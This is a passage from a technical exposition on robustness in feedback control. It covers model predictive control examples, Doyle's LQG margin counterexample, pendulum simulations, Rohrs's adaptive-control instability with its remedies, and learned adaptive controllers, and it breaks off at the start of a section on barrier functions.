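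Their proof compares costs for one fixed plan. Suppose that an error moves the next state from x̂ to x̂ + d. The optimal costs at these two states may differ greatly, because the best plans may differ. But the cost of the shifted plan changes only slightly, say by at most σ(|d|), because the model and the stage cost are continuous. On the model the shifted plan costs at most V⁰(x) − ℓ(x, u), and the optimal plan from the true state costs no more than the shifted one. Hence

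V⁰(x̂ + d) ≤ V⁰(x) − ℓ(x, u) + σ(|d|).

This is the discrete-time ISS-Lyapunov inequality, and Rawlings points out that it does not require the optimal cost or the control law to be continuous.

The rest of the proof guarantees that the shifted plan still satisfies the constraints from the true state. Allan and colleagues let the terminal set contain all states whose terminal cost is at most some τ > 0. The local controller, which supplies the last move of the shifted plan, lowers the terminal cost by at least a fixed amount from any state near the edge of this set. The shifted plan therefore ends strictly inside the set, and a small error can't push its endpoint out. In Teel's example the terminal set is a single point, so the slightest error makes the shifted plan inadmissible. Allan and colleagues also replace strict state constraints with penalties, since a disturbance may make a strict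 constraint impossible to satisfy.

The computer only has to return a plan whose objective value is no higher than the shifted plan's. This matters because solvers for nonlinear problems often stop at a local optimum instead of finding the best plan.

Allan and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the scalar system

x⁺ = x(5u + 1/(1 + (x − 1)²)), with 0 ≤ u ≤ 1.

The control can only push the state away from rest, and using it adds heavily to the cost. The plan has two steps and must end with the state within 0.5 of rest. From 0.655, the state gets there without control, at a cost of about 3.3. From slightly farther out, it would end just outside that range without control, so the controller first pushes it out to 3.41, from where it falls back to 0.5 in one step. This raises the cost to about 23.

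The jump is harmless because the controller steers the state away from it. From just below 0.655, the next state is about 0.586, so a small error does not carry the state back across the jump. In a simulation with disturbances of up to 0.05, the disturbed plan sometimes missed the terminal set after two moves, but one more uncontrolled step brought the state inside.

For any limit on the initial cost, the theorem guarantees tolerance to some model error, though this tolerance may shrink as the limit rises. The theorem does not specify how much error is tolerated, but a later inverted pendulum example gives numbers.

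### The (u, u³) system

The theorem doesn't cover controllers whose plans must end exactly at rest. One of them was long a suspect:

x₁⁺ = x₁ + u, x₂⁺ = x₂ + u³.

Rawlings and three colleagues introduced this example in 1995 to show that a predictive controller's control law and optimal cost can be discontinuous. No continuous feedback can stabilize the system, because the control must be negative when both coordinates are positive and positive when both are negative. A continuous control would pass through zero somewhere in between, and the state would get stuck there.

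Three moves are enough to reach rest from any state. From (1, 1/9), three moves of −1/3 reach it, and with stage cost |x|² + u² the plan costs about 1.9. From a state just below (1, 1/9), three negative moves can't reach rest. They would have to add up to −1, and even equal moves, which lower x₂ the least, lower it by 1/9, which is now too much. The best plan is roughly −4/3, +5/3, −4/3, at a cost of about 20. The cost jumps in this way all along the curve x₂ = x₁³/9, which passes through the rest point, so there are jumps arbitrarily close to rest.

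Allan and Rawlings (2018) prove in *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC* that the controller is robust despite the jump in its cost. After the first move, the remaining two must bring the state to rest. For positive x₁, they can do this only if x₂ is at least x₁³/4, which is well above the curve where the cost jumps. Under the model, every step therefore ends some distance from that curve. At x₁ = 1 the distance is at least 0.127, so a smaller error can't carry the state across.

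This protection weakens closer to rest, and at x₁ = 0.1 the corresponding distance is only about 0.00014. A small error can then push the state across the jump, but the costs on both sides tend to zero as the state approaches rest, so the resulting increase in cost is also small. Allan and Rawlings generalize this in a theorem, which requires that one step of the model always leads into an invariant set whose distance from the jumps grows with the distance from rest. Teel's example violates this condition because its controller steers the state exactly onto the vertical axis, where the cost jumps.

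The controller here can be robust and still be inaccurate. To correct an error of 0.001 in x₂ alone, it must make moves of up to roughly 0.1, because only their cubes affect x₂. The cubic equation, which is also ISS, was inaccurate near rest for a similar reason.

### Doyle's example

A controller without jumps can also be fragile. If the model and the controller are both linear, a stable loop has a quadratic Lyapunov function and tolerates some model error. But the error it tolerates can be arbitrarily small, even if the controller is optimal for its model.

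The linear-quadratic regulator measures the whole state and minimizes the integral of xᵀQx + u², where the matrix Q sets the price of being away from rest. The optimal control is u = −Lx for some row of gains L, and the optimal cost V is a quadratic function of the state. Suppose that the real motor delivers m times the commanded control. Then

dV/dt = −xᵀQx − (2m − 1)(Lx)².

For every m above ½, the second term helps V decrease. The system therefore still comes to rest if the motor has any strength greater than half its modelled value. The regulator also tolerates a phase lag of up to 60 degrees at the motor. These margins hold for every such design.

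Usually some state variables can't be measured. The standard solution, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, adds a Kalman filter, which estimates the state by running the model alongside the system and correcting its predictions with noisy measurements. The regulator then acts on this estimate. The combination is optimal if the model is exact and the noise is Gaussian, but Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that it has no guaranteed stability margins.

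Doyle's counterexample is

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w, dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w,

where only x₁ is measured, with noise of intensity 1, and w is random noise of intensity σ. The cost is the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². With a = 2 + √(4 + q) and b = 2 + √(4 + σ), the loop becomes unstable if the motor's strength m exceeds 1 + 1/(ab). Since a and b are both larger than 4, no choice of q and σ tolerates a motor 6.25% stronger than modelled. The table gives the range of m for which the system remains stable.

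| q and σ | Whole state measured | With the Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.47 | 0.921 to 1.056 |
| 10,000 | above 0.02 | 0.990 to 1.0001 |
| 100 million | above 0.0002 | 0.9999 to 1.00000001 |

Raising q and σ widens the full-state regulator's margin but destroys the LQG controller's. Doyle remarks that engineers had often regarded these changes, penalizing control effort less and assuming more noise, as ways to make a design less sensitive.

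The filter's estimate is wrong because it uses the modelled motor strength. If the true motor is stronger, x₂ moves more than the filter predicts, and the filter treats the difference as an effect of the noise w. But in this model w pushes both state variables equally, while the motor pushes only x₂, so the filter corrects its estimate in the wrong direction.

Doyle suggested adding fictitious noise to the filter design. For this system, it helps to pretend that the noise enters only x₂, where the motor acts. With q = 1, the range is then 0.91 to 1.08 for σ = 1 and 0.52 to 6.0 for σ = 1 million. The filter is no longer optimal for the original noise, but the loop regains most of the regulator's margin.

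The example is also relevant to predictive control, because a predictive controller with a linear model, quadratic costs, no constraints and a suitable terminal cost is the linear-quadratic regulator. Stability proofs for predictive controllers usually assume that the whole state is measured, and adding a Kalman filter can reduce the margin just as it does here. Doyle advised designers to test the margins of each design.

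## An inverted pendulum: proved tolerance against observed tolerance

Most standard predictive controllers tolerate some model error, but the theorem that guarantees this gives no number. For a simple enough system we can work the number out by hand. Kuntz and Rawlings (2024), in *Beyond inherent robustness*, use

x⁺ = x + (1 + θ)u, with −1 ≤ u ≤ 1,

which could describe a storage tank or a vehicle on a track. Here θ is the relative error in the strength of the control, and the controller's model has θ = 0. The controller plans two moves with stage cost ½(x² + u²) and must end within 1 of rest, so a plan exists whenever |x| ≤ 3. The best first move is u = −3x/5, limited to ±1.

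Within 5/3 of rest the limit does not matter, and the true system follows

x⁺ = x − (1 + θ)(3x/5) = (0.4 − 0.6θ)x.

Within 5/3 of rest, the state shrinks if the factor 0.4 − 0.6θ lies between −1 and 1, which means −1 < θ < 7/3. Farther out, the control is at its limit and moves the state by 1 + θ toward rest. For θ in the same range, this move is less than 10/3, so the state lands closer to rest than it started, even if it overshoots. The state therefore converges from every starting point that has a plan.

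At θ = −1 the control has no effect, and below that it pushes the state away from rest. Above 7/3, each correction overshoots by more than the last until the control reaches its limit. For θ = 3, a state that starts at 3 moves to −1, 1.4, −1.96 and 2.04, then alternates between the last two values forever. If θ exceeds 11/3, an overshoot can carry the state past 3, where the controller has no plan.

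The optimal cost proves tolerance for every θ between −1 and 7/3, because with one state variable it falls exactly when |x| does. A proof that used only the size of θ could cover only |θ| < 1, because an error of θ = −1 disables the control.

### Ending near rest and reaching it

Kuntz and Rawlings distinguish two properties that authors often call by the same name. They call a system robustly stable if it is ISS with θ as the disturbance, which may leave the state only near rest. A system is strongly stable if, for some δ > 0,

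|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k)

whenever |θ| ≤ δ, even if θ changes at every step. A strongly stable system reaches rest despite the error.

No controller can be strongly stable if the error moves the rest point. If the rest point stays where it is, the controller's costs are quadratic and the rule of motion is continuously differentiable, Kuntz and Rawlings prove that the usual terminal conditions are enough for strong stability. Since the error vanishes at rest and a small θ changes the slopes of the rule of motion only slightly, the error is at most a small multiple of |x| + |u|. The quadratic costs also keep u small near rest. The optimal cost is at most c₂|x|², and a control much larger than |x| would cost more than that by itself. The error is therefore proportional to |x|, and it changes a quadratic cost by at most s(|θ|)|x|², where s is a function that is zero at zero. On the model the optimal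 cost V⁰ falls by at least c₁|x|², so on the true system

V⁰(x⁺) ≤ V⁰(x) − (c₁ − s(|θ|))|x|².

The decrease and the possible increase shrink at the same rate near rest, so any θ with s(|θ|) < c₁ is harmless at every distance from rest within the region the theorem covers.

Their counterexample violates only the smoothness condition. The next state is the square root of |x + (1 + θ)u|, with the sign of x + (1 + θ)u. The controller plans one move, and for |x| ≤ 1 it chooses u = −x, which takes the model to zero in one step. On the true system the next state has size √(|θ||x|), which is larger than |x| whenever |x| is smaller than |θ|. With θ = 0.01, a state at distance 0.0001 moves to 0.001, then to 0.0032, and approaches 0.01. Kuntz and Rawlings prove that the system is robustly stable for errors up to |θ| = 3, but with any nonzero error the state does not reach zero. The slope of the square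 root is infinite at zero, so a small error has a large effect there.

Smoothness is sufficient but not necessary. In another example,

x⁺ = x + ½|x| sin(2π/x) + (1 + θ)u,

the sine oscillates faster and faster near rest, so the rule has no derivative there. Kuntz and Rawlings nevertheless use V = x² to prove strong stability for |θ| ≤ 0.5. As long as the control is below its limit, the distance from rest changes at each step by the factor |0.2 − 0.8θ|(1 + ½ sin(2π/|x|)). Its largest value is below 1 exactly when −0.58 < θ < 1.08, and outside that range there are states arbitrarily close to rest that never get closer. The proof therefore misses only 14% of the tolerance on the negative side. It loses that much by combining the smallest decrease, which occurs where the control is at its limit, with the largest increase, which occurs where it is not. Khalil's lemma had the same weakness for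 the oscillator.

### The simulated pendulum

For a system with two state variables, Kuntz and Rawlings simulate a motor that swings a pendulum from hanging to upright. With x₁ the angle from upright and x₂ the angular velocity,

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = sin x₁ − rx₂ + gu, with −1 ≤ u ≤ 1,

where r is air resistance and g is the motor gain. The controller's model has r = 0 and g = 5. It also uses a crude time step, which multiplies the current rate of change by 0.1 seconds and ignores any change in that rate during the step. The controller plans 20 steps ahead.

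The controller tolerates large errors in the gain. The pendulum still reaches upright with a true gain of 2, 3, 8, 11 or 14, although at 14 it first swings back and forth heavily. At 1 the motor can't overcome gravity, so the pendulum doesn't reach upright. The controller also fails at 25, and at −1, where the motor turns the wrong way.

A linear calculation agrees with these runs. Near upright, the controller acts almost like the feedback u = −0.96x₁ − 0.99x₂, which stabilizes the pendulum for gains between about 1 and 20. Below 1, the motor's response to a small tilt is weaker than gravity. Above 20, each correction overshoots by more than the last, because the controller can change its command only ten times a second.

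Air resistance of 1, 4 or 9 causes no failure. Kuntz and Rawlings count a resistance of 25 among the breakdowns, but that run is less conclusive because the simulation lasted only five seconds. At that resistance, the motor can turn the pendulum at no more than 0.2 radians per second even at full power, so the pendulum needs over 15 seconds to reach upright. The upright position is still stable at that resistance, according to the linear calculation.

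The theorem covers this pendulum, but only for errors below some δ. In the paper's notation, the crude time step alone is an error of size 1, so the theorem applies to these runs only if δ is larger than 1. Kuntz and Rawlings do not compute δ, so there is no proved tolerance to compare with the wide tolerance seen in the simulations.

### A bound for every horizon

Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, do compute one, for a different pendulum. They measure error by the proportional mismatch, which is the largest value of

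|g(x, u) − f(x, u)| / (|x| + |u|)

over a given region of states and all allowed controls, where f is the model's next state and g the true one. A limit on this mismatch is a proportional error bound that also counts the control. Schimperna, Worthmann and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Model Predictive Control*, identify such bounds as a key element in proving that a predictive controller with an imperfect model brings the state to rest.

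Earlier bounds on the tolerated mismatch got worse as the planning horizon grew. Liu, Shi and De Schutter (2024) prove a bound in *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control* in which the effect of the error grows like L²ᴺ when L is above 1, where N is the horizon and L is the Lipschitz constant of one step of the model. For L = 1.076, the value for Moldenhauer and colleagues' pendulum, this factor is about 730 at 45 steps and over two million at 100. Liu and colleagues call their bound conservative because the Lipschitz constant is the only property of the system it uses.

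Moldenhauer and colleagues avoid this growth by using the fact that a good plan brings the state close to rest long before a long horizon ends. They assume that the best plan's total cost of reaching rest is at most B times the state-dependent part of the first stage cost, for some number B. Each step of the plan then accounts for at least 1/B of the remaining cost, so after N₀ steps the remaining cost is at most a multiple of (1 − 1/B)^N₀. The proof tracks the error's growth for only N₀ steps and uses the small remaining cost to bound everything later. N₀ can be chosen to give the best bound, so making the actual horizon longer than N₀ does not weaken it.

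Their pendulum follows

dx₂/dt = 1.25 sin x₁ − x₂ + u, with −20 ≤ u ≤ 20,

and the stage cost is 10x₁² + x₂² + 0.1u². The region covers angles within 90 degrees of upright and speeds up to 2 radians per second. Simulations from a grid of starting states give B ≈ 9.6. The model is a standard fourth-order Runge–Kutta approximation with a step of 0.1 seconds, and the "true" system is the same equation solved with a thousand smaller steps. The mismatch between them is about 1.5 millionths. It contains no physical error at all, such as a wrong motor gain or missing friction.

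The theorem guarantees stability at this mismatch for every horizon of 45 steps or more. Because this controller has no terminal constraint or terminal cost, the proof needs at least 44 steps to rule out plans that postpone problems until after the horizon, even if the model is perfect. With the published constants, the formulas give a largest tolerated mismatch of about 3 millionths for 45 steps, 11 millionths near 58 steps and 7 millionths for very long horizons. Liu and colleagues' bound covers the measured mismatch only for a small range of horizons.

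Discounting future costs by 5% per step raises the long-horizon figure from 7 to about 11 millionths. Discounting uses up almost half of the proof's margin because it reduces the penalty for leaving the task unfinished. But it also reduces the weight of errors late in the plan, and in this example that effect is larger.

### Comparing the two on one scale

The errors in Kuntz and Rawlings's simulations are far larger. Their crude time step alone produces a proportional mismatch of about 0.025, and a motor gain of 14 instead of 5 produces one of about 0.9. But the ratio of 0.9 to 7 millionths does not measure how conservative the proof is, because the two pendulums have different damping, motors and cost functions.

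A fairer comparison uses the second pendulum for both tolerances. One unit of control changes its next state by about 0.096, so a mismatch of 7 millionths corresponds to an error of 0.007% in the strength of the motor. Near upright, a long-horizon controller acts like the linear-quadratic regulator, here u = −9.2x₁ − 4.1x₂. A linear calculation shows that the pendulum still comes to rest under this control if the motor has between 14% and 490% of its modelled strength.

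This comparison still slightly understates the theorem's guarantee, which covers every error of a given size, not just motor errors. An error that always pushes in the most damaging direction can hold the pendulum away from upright at a mismatch of 0.032, but for small motions a quadratic Lyapunov function can prove stability under every error up to about 0.026.

| Second pendulum | Proportional mismatch | Equivalent motor error |
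|---|---|---|
| Measured error of the numerical model | 0.0000015 | 0.0016% |
| Tolerated according to the theorem, long horizons | 0.000007 | 0.007% |
| Tolerated according to a quadratic V, small motions | 0.026 | 27% |
| Worst-direction error that prevents rest | 0.032 | 34% |
| Weakened motor that fails | 0.083 | 86% |

Allowing for the worst direction reduces the tolerance from 0.083 to 0.032, a factor of less than 3. The theorem's figure is more than 3,000 times smaller than that. Some of this gap may arise because the theorem also covers large angles and a motor at its limit, which the linear calculation leaves out, but most of it comes from the proof's estimates.

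### Where the proof loses its tolerance

For long horizons, the theorem compares the proved decrease with the mismatch multiplied by about 110,000, which is the product of four factors.

The first is 10.8, because the error can grow with the size of the control, |u|, and the proof allows |u| to be as large as the cost bound B permits. The second is √10, or about 3.2, because the proof allows the whole error to act on the angle, which the cost weights ten times as heavily as the speed, while a motor error acts almost entirely on the speed.

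B contributes another factor of 9.6. The proof uses B to bound the size of the next state and of the planned states that follow. This bound allows 10x₁² + x₂² to grow almost tenfold in one step, but near upright it never grows under the controller.

The largest factor, about 336, is the growth of the error along the plan. The proof compares the costs from the predicted and true next states by applying the same sequence of control moves to both. Without feedback, an upright pendulum magnifies a small displacement by about 7.5% per step, so the Lipschitz constant of 1.076 is nearly exact. The estimate of how fast the planned states shrink is much less accurate. B alone guarantees only that they shrink by about 5% per step, which is too slow to offset the growth of the error. The contributions of successive steps therefore keep increasing, and by the best cutoff, at about 77 steps, they add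 up to 168 times the first. The factor of 336 is twice this sum because the cost is quadratic.

Near upright, the planned states actually shrink by about 25% per step. At that rate the contributions would fall with each step and add up to only about 5 times the first, which alone would make the tolerated mismatch about thirty times larger. Moldenhauer and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds "may still be fairly conservative" and plan to improve them by accounting for how errors shrink near rest under a linear-quadratic regulator.

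## Adaptive control with missing dynamics: Rohrs's counterexample

The pendulum models described the motion slightly inaccurately, but they included the pendulum's whole state. Many models omit part of the state. For example, a motor takes a moment to deliver the force a controller commands, and a model without this lag treats the delivered force v as equal to the command u. The resulting error depends on earlier commands, so it may be zero or large at the same modelled state. The error therefore can't be bounded at each modelled state unless something else already limits the commands.

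A controller with fixed settings usually tolerates a short lag. In the early 1980s, engineers found that a short lag could make controllers that adjust their own settings fail, despite a Lyapunov proof that they were stable.

### A controller that tunes itself

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces adaptive control to the autopilots of the 1950s. Aircraft respond differently at different speeds and altitudes, so one fixed controller setting works for only a small part of a flight. The MIT rule of 1958 changed each setting in the direction that reduced the current tracking error. The rule could go unstable, and researchers soon began to derive the adjustment from a Lyapunov function instead.

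Suppose the controlled system, or plant, is dx/dt = −x + 2u, and the designer does not know the coefficient −1. The state should follow a reference model, dx_m/dt = −3x_m + 3r, where r is the reference input. The controller applies

u = −kx + 1.5r,

and a feedback gain of k = 1 would make the two equations identical. Let e = x − x_m be the tracking error and g = k − 1 the gain error. Then de/dt = −3e − 2gx. The controller can't measure g, but it can adjust k by the rule dk/dt = xe. Take

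V = ½e² + g².

The rate of change of V is e(−3e − 2gx) + 2g(xe) = −3e², because the adjustment rule makes the terms with the unknown g cancel. V therefore never increases, so e and g stay bounded. For every bounded reference, e also tends to zero, though proving this takes a further argument.

When the tracking error e is zero, V stays constant however wrong k is, so the proof doesn't show that k approaches 1. If an error d enters the plant's equation, then dV/dt = −3e² + ed, and V is guaranteed to decrease only where |d| < 3|e|. The boundary of every sublevel set contains states with e = 0, so the error budget is zero.

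The proof also needs a plant of the assumed order. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists the corresponding assumptions for one discrete-time design: the designer must know the delay, the sign of the control's first effect, and upper bounds on the plant's order.

### The counterexample

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, broke the assumption about order. The full version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985), uses the plant

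2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

Here s stands for differentiation with respect to time. The first factor is the plant above, and the second is a fast, well-damped lag between the command and the delivered control. The lag adds two state variables that the model lacks.

With a fixed feedback gain k, the characteristic polynomial of the loop is

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k.

By the Routh criterion, a standard test on the coefficients, the loop is stable when k > −0.5 and 31 · 259 > 229 + 458k. The second condition simplifies to k < 17.03. At this upper limit, the loop oscillates at √259 ≈ 16.1 radians per second. The ideal gain of 1 is far below the limit, so the lag does not destabilize a fixed controller with that gain.

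The adaptive controller of Rohrs and colleagues also adjusts h, the factor on the reference, by the rule dh/dt = −re. It starts from k = 0.65 and h = 1.14. Some of their simulations add a disturbance to the measured output.

| Reference | Disturbance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | no instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable within about 70 seconds |
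| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | slow drift, then unstable within about 560 seconds |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | slow drift, then unstable within about 1,120 seconds |

The last run is the easiest to work out. Since the reference is zero, the tracking error is the measured output y itself, and the gain grows at the rate y². For a slowly changing k, the feedback reduces the disturbance D to y = D/(1 + 2k). So

dk/dt = D²/(1 + 2k)²,

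and (1 + 2k)³ grows by 6D² every second. The gain never stops rising. On the modelled plant this would do no harm, because that plant is stable for every positive k. On the true plant with D = 3, the gain passes 17.03 after about 800 seconds, and a growing oscillation follows. The time needed is inversely proportional to D², as Rohrs and colleagues also note. A sensor bias of 0.03 would take about three months to cause the same failure.

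With a constant reference of 2, any pair of settings with h = k + ½ gives perfect tracking. A sinusoidal disturbance of any frequency can push the settings along this line. The rule for h keeps the average tracking error close to zero, but the rule for k also contains the square of the error, whose average is positive. If the error oscillates with amplitude A, both settings rise at roughly A²/4 per second until the loop becomes unstable.

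Fast inputs can cause instability well before k reaches 17.03. If y and e oscillate at the same frequency, their product generally has a nonzero average, so k changes steadily. The control law multiplies k by y, so this change produces an oscillation of growing amplitude at the same frequency. At 16.1 radians per second, the loop delays the oscillation by half a cycle (180 degrees) and the feedback reverses its sign, so it returns in step and reinforces itself. At 8 radians per second, the lag is only 133 degrees, according to a 1983 draft of the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, and the simulated system stayed stable with a reference input at that frequency.

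Drift is more dangerous when the lag is less damped. Rohrs and colleagues also tried 100/(s² + 8s + 100), for which the fixed-gain limit is only 4.36. With this lag, a disturbance of 0.1 sin 8t caused instability in about the same time as one five times larger had with the earlier lag.

### The small-gain theorem

Proving that a loop tolerates missing dynamics requires a bound that relates the whole history of the command to the whole history of the error. The small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, uses such bounds. If two stable systems feed each other and the product of their gains is below 1, the loop is stable because a signal shrinks each time it goes round. For linear systems, the gain is the H∞ norm, whose reciprocal gave the oscillator's complex stability radius.

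The ISS form replaces the product with a composition of functions. Suppose that, once the effect of the starting state has faded, the first system's state stays within γ₁₂(sup|x₂|) and the second's within γ₂₁(sup|x₁|). Mironchenko states a version of the theorem by Jiang, Teel and Praly: if

γ₁₂(γ₂₁(r)) < r for every r > 0,

and this still holds after both gains are enlarged slightly by some function of class K∞, the combined system is ISS. Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, extend the condition to any finite number of subsystems.

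A system can diverge even when each of its parts is stable on its own. Mironchenko gives the example dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂x₁² and dx₂/dt = −x₂. Each part converges to zero on its own, but x₂ acts on x₁ like the fading disturbance in Sontag's counterexample, and from (2, 2) x₁ goes to infinity in about 0.35 seconds. The first part is not ISS with respect to x₂, so it has no gain to use in the theorem.

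The ISS form is easy to apply to Rohrs's plant with a fixed gain k and no reference. If the delivered control v stays within some bound, the output eventually stays within twice that bound. The lag is so well damped that v practically never exceeds the largest command, which is k times the largest output. The theorem therefore proves stability only when 2k < 1, or k < 0.5, which excludes the ideal gain of 1. Because the proof uses only the sizes of signals, it also has to cover feedback with the wrong sign, and that loop does become unstable at k = 0.5.

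A better proof keeps the modelled feedback loop together and treats only the difference between v and u as the error. Write this difference as Δ times the command, where

Δ = −(s² + 30s)/(s² + 30s + 229).

The small-gain condition then holds if, at every frequency ω,

|Δ(iω)| < √((1 + 2k)² + ω²)/(2k).

The right-hand side limits how large the missing dynamics can be for the proof to hold. At k = 1 this limit is 1.5 for slow signals and increases with frequency. The true |Δ| peaks at 1.157, near 21 radians per second.

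| What the proof uses about the lag | Fixed gains proved stable |
|---|---|
| Largest delivered control relative to largest command | 0 to 0.5 |
| Largest value of \|Δ\| over all frequencies | 0 to 3.18 |
| Value of \|Δ\| at each frequency | 0 to 17.02 |
| The full equations | 0 to 17.03 |

The third proof is almost exact because |Δ| comes closest to its limit near the frequency at which the loop starts to oscillate. An engineer can often measure |Δ| by driving the plant with sine waves, without identifying the missing state.

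None of these proofs covers the adaptive controller. As k grows, the tolerated |Δ| falls toward 1 at every frequency, and the lag's |Δ| exceeds 1 above about 10.7 radians per second. The adjustment mechanism also has infinite gain, as Rohrs and colleagues prove, because a sinusoidal error of fixed size can produce a response that grows forever. The product of the two gains therefore cannot be below 1, however small the missing dynamics are. The original stability proofs did not need a finite gain because they relied on the phase of the modelled loop never exceeding 90 degrees, but a lag in the motor breaks that condition at high frequencies.

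### Was the example realistic?

The 1983 draft concluded that existing adaptive algorithms could not count as "serious practical alternatives" to other methods. The 1985 version is milder and accepts adaptive control where engineers can guarantee stability by other means, such as switching to a backup controller. The 1983 draft also credits two colleagues with finding errors in the earlier simulations.

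In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, Karl Johan Åström argued that infinite gain did not capture the whole problem. A constant reference can determine only one setting, but the controller was adjusting two, so disturbances could move them along a line of equally good pairs. A sinusoidal reference at a low enough frequency determines both. Åström's advice was "don't fit a model to bad data." He recommended monitoring the input, and adding a test signal or stopping adaptation when the input carries too little information. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, and includes it among failures that have explanations and remedies.

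The reference at 16.1 radians per second is an odd choice, since even the reference model passes on only 18% of such an oscillation. But the runs with a constant reference are hard to dismiss, because controllers often hold a set point for weeks and sensors have some bias or electrical hum. Åström's explanation of why these runs fail applies to many ordinary installations.

### What the remedies restore

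Annaswamy and Fradkov sort the responses of the 1980s into those that rely on an informative reference and those that modify the adjustment rule.

A reference that keeps varying enough to reveal every gain error is called persistently exciting. In the example with one adjustable gain, even the constant reference r = 2 is enough. Near perfect tracking, the errors follow de/dt = −3e − 4g and dg/dt = 2e, so both decay like e^(−1.5t). The system is then exponentially stable and tolerates some model error. Rohrs and colleagues warn that this tolerance may be extremely small, and that the excitation must be strong at low frequencies, where the model is accurate. The excitation also disturbs a plant that might otherwise be running steadily.

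A dead zone stops the adjustment when the tracking error is small. If |d| ≤ ε in the first-order example, V still falls wherever |e| > ε/3, so a dead zone of that width stops the gain from changing where V may not fall. In Rohrs's run with the constant disturbance, any dead zone wider than 0.086 would halt the drift before the gain reached 17.03. The designer has to know a bound on the disturbance, and loses the guarantee that the error tends to zero. *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019), for example, proves only that the error converges to the dead zone.

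Leakage pulls the gain steadily toward zero, or toward a prior guess. With dk/dt = xe − σk, the same V satisfies

dV/dt ≤ −2e² − σg² + σ + d²/4.

The bound on dV/dt now has a negative term in the gain error too, and apart from the constant σ term it is an ISS-Lyapunov inequality. With σ = 0.01, the gain in the constant-disturbance run settles near 5.8. But the leak acts even when the model is exact. On the unstable plant dx/dt = x + 2u with no reference, it lowers the gain until the feedback barely keeps the state from growing, and the state settles 0.07 from zero instead of at zero. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such modifications to regularization in machine learning.

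The leakage inequality handles an outside disturbance of any size. With missing dynamics, however, d is 2(v − u), and the command contains the product kx. The increase in V can therefore grow as the fourth power of the distance from the desired state, while the decrease grows only as the square, so this argument covers only a limited region. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) likewise notes that unmodelled dynamics generally make adaptive guarantees non-global.

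Projection, which keeps the gain within a fixed range, gives a global result for Rohrs's plant. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) fix h at 1.5 and cap the size of the feedback gain at 16.7, just under the stability limit. They prove that all signals stay bounded for every bounded reference and every starting state, provided the gain starts within its range. In their proof, a large tracking error quickly drives the gain to this cap, where the loop behaves almost like a stable fixed-gain loop and its quadratic Lyapunov function decreases when the state is large.

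This part of the proof is very conservative. The Lyapunov function tolerates a departure of only about 0.00000005 from the limiting gain, and the final bound is more than 20 million times the largest reference value. In simulation the signals are far smaller. With the destabilizing reference from the first row of the table, the gain reaches the region near its limit after 1,377.5 seconds and stays there. Without projection the same run becomes unstable. A constant reference of 10 produces a limit cycle, so bounded signals don't guarantee good tracking. Choosing the limit also requires some knowledge of the missing dynamics. At a fixed gain of 16.7, oscillations take about 16 seconds to shrink by a factor of e, so a lower limit is better if the designer knows that the allowed range still includes the ideal gain.

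Some adaptive controllers do have a finite gain. *Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) proves that, for one such design, the starting state and past disturbances have effects that are at most proportional to their size and fade exponentially. The small-gain theorem then guarantees that the design tolerates sufficiently small missing dynamics.

### Learned adaptive controllers

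Neural networks can represent more kinds of friction and load than a short list of adjustable gains, but only as functions of their inputs. In *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) add learned components to a classical adaptive robot controller, which reduces tracking error by 41% on a simulated two-joint arm under nominal friction. One network estimates whatever the standard equations leave out, as a function of joint positions and velocities. The robust version of their stability theorem allows for the network's error multiplied by the steepness of V, as in the central inequality. They estimate that the steepness reaches up to about 600 in the region they consider, so an error of 0.01 could add about 6 per second to V.

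This formulation assumes that no state is missing. However, positions and velocities measured on one side of a joint do not determine joint elasticity forces or friction hysteresis, two of the effects that motivate the paper. The force from a flexible joint depends on how far it has twisted, and hysteresis depends on past motion.

A network can recover some missing state if its inputs include the recent past. Li (2026), in *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, predicts the next output from a fixed number of past outputs and controls, and refits the model to all the data at every step. For Rohrs's plant sampled at regular intervals, three past outputs and three past controls would determine the next output exactly, apart from noise. If the model uses too few past values or the network can't represent the plant, a discrepancy remains. Li proves that the loop stays stable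 if the discrepancy is small enough, with a residual tracking error that depends on the size of the discrepancy. Larger networks may reduce the discrepancy, but they may also reduce the maximum discrepancy for which the proof holds.

Li keeps the network's parameters in a bounded set, much as projection does for a feedback gain, and shows by example that without this bound the output can double at every step even though each new estimate fits all the past data perfectly. The theorem also requires that the control stay bounded whenever the output does. Rohrs's plant violates this condition when sampled fast enough, because holding the output exactly on target at every sample then takes control moves that alternate in sign and grow by a factor approaching 3.7 per step.

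## An automated truck: how far a safety margin gives way

The lag between a command and the resulting force made Rohrs's adaptive controller unstable. When an automated truck follows a car, a similar lag in the truck's brakes can bring it closer to the car than the proof allows, even if the control remains stable. Keeping a safe distance is a different goal from coming to rest, and its proof requires a different function.

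### Barrier functions and safety filters

A barrier function h is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it. If a truck must stay at least 10 metres behind the car ahead, and D is the distance between them, then h = D − 10 is the distance to spare. The truck stays safe if its controller guarantees

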